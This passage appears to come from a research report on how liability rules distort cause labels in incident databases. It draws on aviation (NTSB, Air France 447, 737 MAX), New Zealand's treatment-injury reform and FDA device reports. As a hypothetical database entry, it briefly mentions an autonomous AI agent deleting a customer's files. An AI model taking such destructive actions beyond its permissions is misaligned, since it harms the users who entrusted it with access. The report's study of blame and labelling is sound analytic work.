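When investigators do write a report, they may word it with a lawsuit in mind. Investigators in the privilege study were often told to avoid "gratuitous language like 'these are the best practices in information ...", according to The Stack, a technology news site. A list of best practices raises the question of whether the client followed them, and the answer could decide a negligence case. Some lawyers also tried to prevent risk assessments that made serious weaknesses obvious, for example with red labels,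 according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*.

Defensive wording can affect a cause label even when every statement is true. The software company could truthfully state that "the clinician did not verify the suggested dose", and the hospital that "the software returned an incorrect dose". A journalist may quote only one of these statements, and a database editor who works from the article then sees only that one. A hospital that expects a negligence claim has good reason to blame the software, so defensive wording doesn't always count against the operator. But the nurse has no press office to put out an account, as the hospital and the company probably do.

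Google's early self-driving cars may be a real example. Google published the cars' accident record between 2015 and 2017 and attributed nearly all the collisions to human drivers. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that a surprising number were rear-end collisions. The cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected, in which case both contributed. Elish offers this only as a possibility, and Google's account could be correct. But a reader of the record would need to know that Google had a stake in how the collisions were explained.

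### Lawsuits as a source of incidents

AI incident databases depend on news stories and court papers, and a lawsuit produces both. It usually begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the event to fit a legal claim. If the patient's best claim is against the software company, the complaint will describe a defective design, but if it is for negligence by the hospital's staff, the complaint will attribute the same injury to a failure to check the dose. An editor who relies on the complaint could therefore label the same event differently under different liability rules, which is the liability distortion defined earlier.

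Lawsuits also affect whether an event becomes public. A customer who loses money through a bank's AI agent has no claim under the European directive. The customer may still have a claim under contract law, but the loss is less likely to leave a court record in Europe. Companies can settle other cases before a court decides what happened.

The directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts in cases brought under it. The Commission must put those judgments in a new, free public database. All of them will concern allegedly defective products, so a negligence claim against a hospital would be included only if it was part of such a case. If editors of AI incident databases draw on this collection, they may record more design defects in Europe even if accidents and coding habits stay the same. That increase would come from a change in which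 events get recorded, so it should not count as distortion of the labels.

### Database fields and legal duties

A database designer has to decide what each field means, and the word "responsible" can be ambiguous. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four senses of it. Three of them, causal responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility, roughly match the earlier questions about what contributed to a harm, who must pay and who was at fault. The fourth, role responsibility, covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the nurse's duty to give medicines safely.

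An entry in a field called "responsible party" could refer to any of the four kinds of responsibility. Porter and colleagues assume that an AI system can cause an event but cannot be morally responsible for it, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. They also assume that it cannot be legally responsible, because no legal system treats AI as a person. If a database designer borrows a list of possible parties from liability law, the list will therefore omit the AI system.

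Legal definitions can also move an organisation from one field to another. Suppose the hospital had substantially modified the dosing software before using it. The European directive would then treat the hospital as a manufacturer. A database that followed that definition would move the hospital from the deployer field to the developer field, even though the same people had done the same things.

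Coders may do something similar even when the form doesn't prompt them to. People tend to see whoever broke a rule as the cause of a harm, and many of those rules are legal ones. In American aviation, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. Elish adds that the authorities certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected as designed and the crew lost control. Under the certification rules the autopilot had not malfunctioned, which in Elish's analysis left only the pilots to blame. French investigators described a combination of causes, including poor training and confusing feedback from the aircraft, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

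The effect on coders is still conjecture. The experiments on blame in shared driving varied who made a mistake and whether that driver was a machine, but not who had the legal duty. A researcher could give coders the same account of the wrong dose and tell half that the law makes the nurse responsible for every dose, and the other half that it makes the developer responsible. No published study appears to have done this.

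### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

When an automated system fails, an operator who had little control over it may take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is Elish's first example. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later found systemic problems behind the operators' mistakes, although it wrote that the accident would have been minor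 without human failures.

The headline was partly true, and the journalists had no obvious legal stake in its wording. Elish notes that the article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. A moral crumple zone can therefore form without any influence from a liability rule. Liability might produce human-error labels by creating moral crumple zones, but crumple zones that form without it are a rival explanation for many of those labels.

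A liability sink is a person, often a clinician, on whom legal liability for an AI system's error falls because they are easiest to sue. The nurse would be a liability sink if the patient could prove that the nurse should have checked the dose, but had no practical way to prove what was wrong with the software. The party that is blamed may not be the party that pays. A newspaper might blame the nurse while the hospital pays, or a doctor might be held liable although everyone involved knows that the software was wrong. Only the first case would necessarily make a human-error label public.

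Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the technicians could tell that it had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain. Newspapers first reported the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer's software. The *New York Times* called it a computer mistake. Patients and families also sued the manufacturer, so the label was consistent with the lawsuits. But this timing is enough to explain the label, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of the lawsuits.

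Other writers expect the pattern to recur with newer systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that many current approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto front-line developers and end users, and compares this with car makers who blamed reckless drivers for crashes. Devitt (2022) expects society to punish the soldiers who operate AI targeting systems, while the people who build and deploy the systems may escape punishment. Neither work measures how often this happens.

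### When blaming the AI protects the company

Sometimes a company would benefit from blaming its own product. According to the law firm Baker Botts, some AI developers have tried to argue in court that the AI system, not the company, caused the harm. Nobody can sue the system, so the victim might get nothing if a court accepted this argument. California law now rules out this defense.

This complicates any search for liability distortion in AI databases. A record such as "autonomous agent deleted the customer's files" could have come from the developer's own statement, even though it seems to reflect badly on the developer and looks like the opposite of a human-error label. It also leaves out whoever gave the agent permission to delete files. A researcher who looked only for an excess of operator-error labels would miss this record.

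The California law offers a possible test. If developers described their systems as autonomous partly to avoid liability, they should do so less often in California disputes after 1 January 2026, and might mention users' mistakes more often. But the law restricts only what a defendant may argue in a civil case, so a company can still call its system autonomous in a press release, and journalists can still repeat the description.

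### How mislabelling changes the totals

An invented example shows how much these routes could matter. Suppose 100 incidents occur, 60 caused mainly by the system's design and 40 mainly by its operators. Coders in Country A and Country B each label all 100. Both groups mislabel 5 per cent of the operator incidents as design incidents. Country A's coders also mislabel half of the design incidents as operator errors, while Country B's mislabel a fifth.

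| | Operator incidents labelled "operator" | Design incidents labelled "operator" | Recorded operator share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Country A | 38 | 30 | 68% |
| Country B | 38 | 12 | 50% |

In general, let p be the true operator share, a the fraction of design incidents that coders label "operator", and b the fraction of operator incidents that they label "design". Then

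recorded operator share = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

For Country A this gives 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68.

In Country A, design is the main cause of 30 of the 68 incidents with an operator label, or 44 per cent. A regulator there who relied on the labels would think that operators cause about two thirds of the incidents and might order more training. If the countries differ only in their liability rules, the gap of 18 percentage points between them is liability distortion. Country B's figure is also 10 points too high. Comparing the countries can't explain that error, which might come from hindsight or a tendency to excuse machines.

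The recorded share alone is not enough to work out the true share, because the database would also show 68 per cent if operators had caused 68 of the incidents and all were labelled correctly. Independent investigators would have to re-examine a sample of incidents to estimate a and b. The formula then gives the true share, which in Country A is (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.05) = 0.4.

Labelling errors can also cancel out in the totals. If coders mislabelled 12 incidents in each direction, the operator share would still be the correct 40 per cent, although 24 of the 100 records were wrong. If instead every label were correct but half the design incidents never became public, the database would hold 40 operator incidents and 30 design incidents, making the operator share 57 per cent. Re-examining the labels would not reveal this problem, because the missing incidents would not be in the sample.

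## How far does aviation keep cause apart from blame?

Aviation, the field from which AI researchers borrowed the idea of an incident database, has tried for about ninety years to let investigators name a cause without deciding who should pay. Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Annex 13 defines "causes" as the actions, omissions, events and conditions that led to the accident, and naming one does not imply that anybody was at fault. Courts and prosecutors may hold inquiries separate from the safety investigation.

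Jurors can treat a cause as an accusation no matter how "cause" is defined, so the United States also has a rule about what a jury may see. The rule is older than Annex 13.

### Publication in exchange for a ban

Rosa (2018), in *Federal Accident Investigations*, traces the American rule to a dispute about secrecy. In 1926 Congress told the Department of Commerce to investigate air crashes. The department published a few reports that named the airline and the probable cause, the industry objected, and for several years the public got only tables of statistics. A main worry among officials was that lawyers would use the findings to win damages, perhaps enough to put some companies out of business. They also thought pilots would stop talking to investigators, who had no power to compel them.

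The policy collapsed after a 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous American football coach. Investigators gave conflicting explanations and had to retract them. In 1934 Congress compromised. The department had to publish a report on the probable cause of every fatal accident and gained the power to subpoena witnesses, but nobody could use the reports as evidence in court.

This is good evidence that liability can keep causes out of the public record, since officials gave lawsuits as a reason. It is weaker evidence about the remedy, because the 1934 law both compelled publication and banned the reports from court, and we can't separate the two effects. The history also doesn't show whether investigators had been choosing different causes when they feared a lawsuit.

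The ban now covers accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American transport accidents. Under federal law (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)), no part of such a report "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". Courts have read this more narrowly than it is written. Since two appeals court decisions in the 1960s, according to Rosa, they have generally admitted the investigators' factual reports, on matters such as the aircraft's flight path, but excluded the NTSB's opinion on the probable cause of the crash.

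Separating the facts from the probable cause has become harder because the NTSB now often puts both in a single document. In 2018 a federal court in Louisiana struck out one of these combined reports entirely. The statutory ban also fails if no lawyer alerts the court to it. This apparently happened in an Arizona suit over the crash of a kit aircraft, where an expert told the jury that he agreed with the NTSB's probable cause.

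Companies can also benefit from the ban. *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), a federal court ruling, records that the plaintiffs wanted to use the NTSB report on the 1989 crash, while General Electric and United Airlines asked the court to exclude it. The ban covers only civil suits for damages, so newspapers, customers and employers deciding whether to keep a pilot can still use the report.

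### How the Board arrives at a probable cause

An NTSB report lists findings, the investigators' conclusions about what happened, including which possible causes they ruled out. The probable cause is much shorter, usually a sentence or two, and is followed by any contributing factors. Staff write a draft, and the Board's five members vote on the probable cause and on any changes, according to NTSB (2024) guidance.

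A database that copies only the probable cause from an accident report can leave out companies that contributed to the accident. In its report on a 2002 coach crash in New York State, the Board gave the probable cause as the driver falling asleep after deliberately failing to rest. It listed as contributing factors a second driver who let him carry on and poor oversight by the coach company and its parent. It also listed the lack of seat restraints as contributing to the severity of the injuries.

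Members can also disagree about the order of causes. American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001 after the co-pilot's rudder movements tore off the aircraft's tail fin. The airline's training and the sensitivity of the Airbus rudder system both contributed. Elias (2006) writes in *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board*, a report for Congress, that a split Board reversed the order its staff had recommended, putting more emphasis on the rudder design and less on the training. The former chairman, Ellen Engleman Conners, said that American and Airbus had both lobbied members intensely, but that lobbying had delayed investigations without changing their results.

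Elias gives a reason for the change other than lobbying. The Board had already issued recommendations on training, and the new order matched its new recommendations on rudder design. Two dissenting members replied that a probable cause should reflect the evidence, not the remedy the Board wanted to promote. Whatever the majority's motive, the members had the same evidence and disagreed about emphasis. Each possible answer favored a party with money at stake.

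Separating the probable cause from liability also prevents courts from reviewing it. In 2006, private pilot Georgina Joshi and her four passengers died in a crash near Bloomington, Indiana, which the NTSB attributed to her descending too low on approach. Her father hired engineers, who concluded that she had swerved to avoid another aircraft and that air traffic controllers were at fault. The Board examined their work, rejected it and kept its label. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that it could not review the decision, because a probable cause has no legal consequences. Green and Pounian (2016), in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*, object that this leaves families with no independent way to correct a mistaken finding. Both work for a law firm that represents crash victims, but the problem they describe is real.

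### Investigators who may become defendants

The NTSB has a small staff, so it asks outside organisations to help. Under its party system, the manufacturer, the airline and others with useful expertise join the investigation, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, takes part in every one. These parties cannot assign lawyers to the investigation. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, they help gather the facts and check the factual reports but do not write the analysis, though they may submit their own proposed cause to the public file.

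The research organisation RAND reviewed this arrangement in 1999 at the NTSB's request. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that it worked well in most circumstances despite inherent conflicts of interest. They found that concern about these conflicts was growing as crashes became more expensive for companies and NTSB findings became more important in litigation. Their recommendations included more use of impartial experts from universities and government laboratories, and a "more expansive statement of causation". According to Kahl's review for an air-crash group, *The Book Shelf* (2001), they also suggested letting claimants petition the Board with new evidence from lawsuits.

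An investigator can miss evidence held in a company's files. After a fuel tank on TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, Boeing joined the investigation as a party. Boeing had studied heating in the centre fuel tank of a military aircraft in 1980, but the NTSB did not receive that study until June 1999, according to *Transportation Safety* (1999), an inquiry by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Boeing's military division had written the study for the Air Force, so the delay doesn't prove that anyone hid it. But the NTSB depended on Boeing to know that it had the study and to hand it over.

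Change since the RAND review has been modest. By 2006 the NTSB had formal agreements with NASA and worked closely with several military laboratories, but Elias reports that outside experts still had a supporting role while manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions had a central one. Families' lawyers still had no part in investigations in February 2025, according to Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*. RAND had also warned about resources. NTSB (2025) budget testimony shows that the agency's staff fell from 445 in the 2024 financial year to 412 in June 2025.

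### How often do the reports name people?

The Board says it looks beyond the individual when it investigates. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, its chair, Homendy (2026), called human error in complex systems "a consequence", not a cause. The meeting concerned the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people. One of her examples was the 2014 break-up of SpaceShipTwo, an experimental spacecraft. The probable cause was the builder's failure to protect against a single human error, not the error itself.

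Homendy chose her examples, so they show what the Board can do but not how often it does it. For *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson each independently sorted every probable cause and contributing factor in all 114 full accident reports that the NTSB adopted from 1996 to 2004. "Individual" causes include errors by crews, drivers and maintenance workers, while "organisational" causes cover companies and regulators. Where their counts differed, the table gives both.

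| Share of reports that cite | 30 aviation reports | 114 reports on all transport |
|---|---|---|
| an individual cause | 70–73% | 59–67% |
| an organisational cause | 63% | 77–83% |
| an individual cause but no organisational one | 30% | 13–14% |
| an organisational cause but no individual one | 23–27% | 29–35% |

Holloway and Johnson conclude that the NTSB does not stop once it finds someone to blame. Their figures support this for transport as a whole, but the support is weakest in aviation, which accounts for nine of the 15 or 16 reports that cite individuals without an organisation. The study also leaves out the short "briefs" that the NTSB writes on most smaller accidents, where investigators have less time to look beyond the pilot.

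Richard Holden's *People or Systems?* (2009) reached a more critical conclusion from the probable causes of major American airline accidents, nearly all of which named people's actions. This conflicts less with Holloway and Johnson's result than it seems to, because a report that names both a pilot and an airline can count as evidence for both. A later, more informal tally, Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*, had scored 8.5 of 17 reports as blaming individuals by May 2021.

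None of these counts can show an effect of liability. The ban on using NTSB reports as evidence covers pipelines as well as aircraft, yet causes involving individuals appear in about 70 per cent of the aviation reports and only 27 to 36 per cent of the 11 pipeline reports. The difference probably arises because pilots have more opportunity than pipeline workers to make the last mistake before an accident.

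### Air France 447

Accidents with more than one official inquiry show more clearly how a label depends on its author. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. In its 2012 final report, France's safety investigation agency, the BEA, found that after the speed sensors iced up, the crew made inputs that destabilised the aircraft and never recognised that it had stalled. The reasons it gave for a trained crew acting this way included a lack of practice in flying manually at high altitude and the failure of the airline and regulators to notice that other crews had also struggled with lost speed readings.

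French magistrates were meanwhile conducting a criminal investigation of Air France and Airbus, and had appointed their own experts. A first panel described both human and technical failures. A second panel, which Airbus had asked for, reported in 2014 and attributed the crash mainly to the crew's reaction. This finding favoured Airbus, which was a suspect. That is consistent with liability affecting a cause label, though the second panel might also have been right.

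In 2023, the Paris criminal court found that both companies had been negligent but acquitted them, because it saw no certain causal link between that negligence and the crash. Prosecutors appealed. The acquittal was consistent with the BEA's findings, because a safety investigator can list a factor that probably contributed, while a criminal court needs much stronger proof. A database could have included training and oversight in its cause label if it followed the BEA, but would have omitted the companies if it followed that court.

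### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX accidents allow a closer comparison because several governments labelled the same kind of failure. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A false reading triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

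Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 report rather than choosing one probable cause. They listed the factors in chronological order and noted that the order did not indicate importance. The factors included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, the reliance on one sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part and the crew's difficulty in coordinating during many alerts.

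In 2022, Ethiopia's investigators gave repeated commands from MCAS as the most probable cause of the crash and did not name the crew. The NTSB, which took part because Boeing is American, agreed about MCAS but published an objection that the probable cause should also include the crew's inadequate use of trim and engine thrust. It also thought that a foreign object, probably a bird, had damaged the sensor, whereas the Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault. Kroll and colleagues begin their account earlier, with business pressure that led Boeing to suppress safety work on the new system.

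Each government's cause label favored its own side. The Ethiopian state owns Ethiopian Airlines, and the NTSB's version spread responsibility beyond an American manufacturer. But national loyalty doesn't explain why France's BEA also thought the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew, since France is home to Boeing's main rival. Liability explains the NTSB's position even less well. Boeing had agreed in November 2021 to accept liability for compensation in lawsuits brought by the victims' families, a year before the NTSB objected, so naming the crew could no longer save it much money in those cases. Reputation, national pride and honest disagreement about what pilots should be able to handle remain possible explanations.

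### A change in who pays for small-aircraft crashes

In none of these cases did the liability rule change. The United States changed its rule in 1994, when the General Aviation Revitalization Act exempted the makers of small aircraft from most product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. AVweb's *GARA* explains that this shifted much of the exposure to pilots, mechanics, owners and parts suppliers. Exceptions include claims by people on the ground and cases where the maker concealed a defect from the FAA.

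In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to study what people do when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. Manufacturers had built these aircraft decades earlier and couldn't go back and change them, so any sudden difference at the limit should come from owners and pilots. According to Tabarrok's own summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), the end of the manufacturer's liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 per cent in the probability of an accident. Helland and Tabarrok attribute the fall mainly to modest changes in how much, and in what conditions, people flew.

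So the law seems to have changed behaviour, but the accident rate can't show whether it also changed labels. Liability gives people a strong reason to care about the label because, as AVweb notes, product liability suits often depend on whether pilot error was the only proximate cause. For old aircraft, the incentives were mixed after 1994. A manufacturer that no longer faced liability had less reason to blame the pilot, while an injured passenger who could sue only the pilot or the mechanic had more.

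An invented example shows why comparing labels before and after a change in the law could mislead. Suppose that pilots cause 75 of every 100 accidents, and that the change makes them more careful and prevents 14 of those 75. Pilots then cause 61 of the remaining 86 accidents, or 71 per cent. Suppose also that investigators start to label four of the other 25 accidents as pilot error. The recorded share is then 65 out of 86, or 76 per cent, which is almost the same as before, even though both behaviour and labelling have changed.

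A better test would check the official labels against the evidence in individual cases. Researchers could take accidents to aircraft just under and just over 18 years old, hide the aircraft's age and the official probable cause, and ask independent coders to label each accident from the factual file. If the official labels differed from the coders' labels more often on one side of the 18-year limit after 1994, but not before, liability would be a plausible reason. The comparison with earlier years is needed because older aircraft may break down more often.

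### What pilots report about themselves

Aviation also collects reports from the people who made the mistakes. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it publishes anything, and it has no power to punish anyone. The FAA pays for the system but does not learn who sent a report unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

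A reporter who broke a rule also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or the suspension of the person's licence if

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
- the person sent the report within ten days.

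None of this prevents a passenger from suing.

The reports help explain how errors happen, because a pilot can describe what was confusing about a display or an instruction. They can't show how common each cause is. NASA does not check most accounts against other evidence, and people choose whether to report. The immunity probably affects that choice, because it benefits someone who has broken a rule but not a pilot who only noticed a badly designed switch. It also gives the reporter a reason to describe a rule violation as a slip. Removing one penalty can therefore make people more candid about an event and still influence how they describe its cause.

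### What AI databases borrowed

The AI databases borrowed aviation's shared, searchable record but not the institutions that supply it with facts. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, take control of wreckage and read flight recorders. It has occasionally applied those powers to automated road vehicles, including after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its investigators wrote much of what a later reader might use to challenge the Board's own cause label. AI databases mostly have news stories and court papers instead.

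The databases also lack aviation's partial protection from lawsuits. A volunteer project can keep a reporter's name confidential, but it can't waive a regulator's penalty or prevent its entries from being used in court. Even a ban like the NTSB's would only partly reassure an AI developer that fears discovery, since it covers the agency's report but not the company's own emails and bug reports.

Aviation's cause labels are still open to dispute despite all these protections, but researchers can examine the record of the dispute. Anyone who doubts the Board's emphasis in the Flight 587 report can read the findings, the parties' submissions and the dissent. If an AI database has only the entry "operator error" and a link to a news story, a researcher may be unable to tell who chose those words or what evidence they had.

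## What do medical records show about liability and cause codes?

In 2005 New Zealand changed the legal test for compensating patients injured by their treatment, but the same agency kept deciding the claims. This is one of the closest examples in medicine of the comparison needed to test the liability hypothesis.

### New Zealand stops looking for error

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) runs New Zealand's no-fault scheme. Before the reform, it paid for a medical injury only if it found "medical error" or "medical mishap". The minister's announcement, reproduced in Luntz (2004), *Medical treatment no-fault*, defines an error as a failure by a health professional or organisation to meet a reasonable standard of care. It defines a mishap as a consequence of treatment that was both rare and severe. Rare meant that it followed no more than 1 per cent of such treatments, and severe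 meant death, more than 14 days in hospital or more than 28 days of significant disability.

These definitions gave some patients a reason to allege carelessness. Suppose the same rare drug reaction puts one patient in hospital for 20 days and another for ten, and the second then recovers quickly. The first patient could claim for a mishap, but the second would have to show that somebody made an error.

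Health professionals had a reason to resist that finding, because ACC had to report every medical error to the relevant professional body and to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who handles patients' complaints. The minister, Ruth Dyson, said that the emphasis on fault made them reluctant to take part in claims. The new law replaced both categories with "treatment injury". Treatment must have caused the injury, but the injury doesn't have to be rare or severe or result from an error. ACC now has to report only when it believes there is a risk of harm to the public. It also no longer has to tell practitioners about claims that concern them, as the Ombudsman's *Complaint about Accident Compensation Corporation not notifying health practitioners about treatment injury claims* explains.

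Claims rose quickly after the reform. According to *Treatment Injury in New Zealand* (Todd, 2011), patients made fewer than 3,000 medical claims a year under the old rules, and ACC accepted about 40 per cent of them. In the last year before the reform, it accepted only about 29 per cent. ACC (2025) figures show 3,601 decisions in the first year of the new rules, with 57 per cent accepted. Decisions rose to 8,647 in 2008–09, with 61 per cent accepted, and to 23,838 in 2024–25, with 75 per cent accepted.

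Most of this is weak evidence about honesty or labelling. The reform made the test easier, so more injuries qualified. Todd cites another legal scholar, Ken Oliphant, who attributed most of the first year's increase to people claiming only for the cost of treatment. The new law also applied to claims lodged on or after 1 July 2005, according to Scoop's *New ACC Treatment Injury law fairer and simpler*, so a patient injured in May could have waited for the easier test. The number of decisions nearly tripled between 2008–09 and 2024–25, long after the change, which suggests that something besides the reform also contributed.

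Claims also don't show how often treatment injures people, because many patients who are entitled to compensation never ask for it, according to a summary of *No-Fault Compensation in New Zealand* (Bismark and Paterson, 2006). Three years after the reform, the president of the College of GPs told the NZ Herald that there was no evidence the health service had suddenly become more dangerous.

### What happened to the label

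Before the reform, ACC classified 86 per cent of the medical claims it accepted as mishaps and 14 per cent as errors. Comparing those shares with later ones would be the ideal test, but there are no later shares because ACC stopped making findings of error. Todd reports that it also stopped collecting detailed information about the causes of medical injuries. He concludes that nobody can say confidently whether negligence became more or less common.

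Researchers who used the new claims data had to describe causes differently. *No-fault Compensation for Treatment Injury in New Zealand* (Wallis and Dovey, 2011) analysed 6,007 claims from general practice and other primary care, of which ACC accepted 64 per cent. Its causes are mostly kinds of treatment. Medication accounted for 38 per cent of the injuries, dental treatment for 16 per cent, and injections and vaccinations for 10 per cent. An injury from a prescription for ten times the right dose and an allergic reaction to a correct prescription could both appear under "medication".

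So the same overdose might have gone into the records as "medical error" in 2004 and as a medication injury in 2006. That fits the definition of liability distortion, because the label changed with the rule while the event stayed the same. But the distortion was mechanical, since it came from Parliament removing a category. The figures don't show that doctors, patients or ACC's assessors had previously misdescribed anything. The earlier label wasn't necessarily wrong either, since it included a judgment about fault that the later label omits.

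The reform was also a fairly small legal change. New Zealanders already couldn't sue for damages over injuries that the scheme covers, so doctors didn't face such lawsuits in either 2004 or 2006. The reform changed what patients had to prove and how likely a claim was to lead to a report to the doctor's professional body. Moving from American malpractice law to a no-fault scheme might affect labels much more, or differently.

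Some evidence suggests that people became more open. Malcolm and Barnett (2007), in *Disclosure of treatment injury in New Zealand's no-fault compensation system*, surveyed the 21 district health boards that ran the public hospitals, and 90 per cent replied. The boards reported a high level of disclosure, even of preventable harm, and regarded it as safer than staying silent. Some frontline clinicians disagreed. Since the boards were describing their own conduct, the survey is better evidence of what managers believed than of what staff did.

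Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of medical liability, argued ahead of a March 2026 lecture in Auckland that the reform was due for a review. She said in the University of Auckland's *Medical mishaps and ACC reform* (2026) that people talk more willingly when the question isn't whose fault it was, but that leaving fault out can also weaken the incentive to improve.

### Fault returns with missed diagnoses

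If a surgeon damages a nerve, the patient can point to something the treatment did. But when a doctor overlooks a tumour, the disease does the harm, so the patient has to show that the doctor should have acted differently, which Todd thinks will often amount to proving negligence. Manning (2014), in *Plus ça change, plus c'est la même chose*, doubts that anyone can remove fault from the scheme entirely and calls for vigilance to keep it to a minimum. Upperton (2021), in *A Truly No-Fault Approach to Treatment Injury Cover in Accident Compensation*, also finds elements of fault in the new rules.

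This may affect which injuries appear among the accepted claims. Delayed diagnosis caused 2 per cent of the injuries that Wallis and Dovey counted, but half of the deaths. Perhaps delays are uncommon and dangerous, but patients may also find them harder to prove than a chipped tooth. In that case, the legal test would be keeping some of them out of the data.

ACC's reports about risks to the public differ sharply from its accepted claims. Between July 2005 and June 2010 it made 1,661 of these reports, and by far the most common reason was delay or failure to treat, especially with cancer. The common accepted claims were for things like infected wounds, allergic reactions and bruises. Both come from the same claims process, but a hospital could worry about wound care or missed cancers depending on which it read. Severity can explain much of this difference without liability playing a role,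 since ACC reports an event only when it thinks the public is at risk.

The risk reports also tend not to focus on one person. ACC (2020) said that most of its reports to the Medical Council over the previous decade involved several professionals and a risk that came from "the system of working". It gave this as a reason for releasing only the totals for each medical specialty. There are no equivalent reports from before 2005, so it is unclear whether the reform is responsible for this pattern.

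The test for compensation matters even in schemes called no-fault. Norway's system follows the principle of "no blame", but the injury must still result from treatment failure, according to *Malpractice claims for pancreatic cancer in Norway*. *Compensation Claims After Treatment of Achilles Tendon Ruptures in Norway* examined 146 claims from 2010 to 2020. It defined a treatment error as a mistake in diagnosis, treatment or follow-up that led to an injury that, in the experts' view, following current guidelines would have avoided. The scheme accepted 22 of the 33 claims from patients whose rupture went untreated, but only 30 of the 70 from patients who had had surgery.

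Failure to treat a tendon injury is easier to judge against a guideline than a disappointing operation, because even a competent surgeon can get a poor result. Norwegian claims files should therefore contain many departures from guidelines, and New Zealand files many unexpected effects of ordinary treatment, even if doctors in both countries make the same mistakes.

### Who writes the American device reports

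American patients can still sue, and much of the public record of medical device failures comes from companies they might sue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients may choose to. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* examined 4,994 reports from 2018 on one contraceptive implant and found that the manufacturer had submitted 90 per cent of them.

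Under federal regulations, filing a report is not an admission that the device, the company or its staff caused the event, and the filer may deny it. Like the disclaimer in aviation's Annex 13, this gives a company one less reason to avoid filing, but it doesn't by itself stop a plaintiff's lawyer from obtaining the report.

A report contains several separate descriptions of the event, and they can disagree:

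- The *event type* is "death", "injury", "malfunction" or "other". The person or company filing the report chooses it.
- *Problem codes* say more about what went wrong with the device. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, sorted them into 27 broad categories, one of which is for software.
- The *event description* tells the story in words.
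- The *manufacturer narrative* gives the company's comments and describes any follow-up, as *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains.

A malfunction is a failure of the device to perform as it should. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. User error can also contribute to a reportable event, but it is not one of the event types. A company that thinks a customer misused its product may therefore file the event as a "malfunction" and describe the misuse in the narrative.

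### AI devices: "malfunction" in the code, user error in the text

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 devices that use AI or machine learning to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The event type was "malfunction" in 91 per cent of the reports, compared with 77 per cent for devices without AI. When they read the reports, they found that many of the events labelled "malfunction" were mistakes by a user, technician or analyst.

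A blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth accounted for 275 of the reports, including 231 malfunctions. In one of these, the user had put in an expired cartridge of test strips. According to another, the user had recognised his own mistake and "there was misuse of the device". The company's explanation may well be right in both cases, but a manufacturer that expects a product liability claim also benefits from a record of misuse. Only somebody who had examined the meter and the strips could tell whether the explanation was accurate.

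The second example is harder to classify. In January 2019 a patient's heart scan, analysed with HeartFlow's software, came back negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the first result was wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the false result to an analyst's mistake and cleared the software. Whether that finding moves responsibility away from the company depends on who employed the analyst. If HeartFlow did, the developer made the error even though its algorithm worked.

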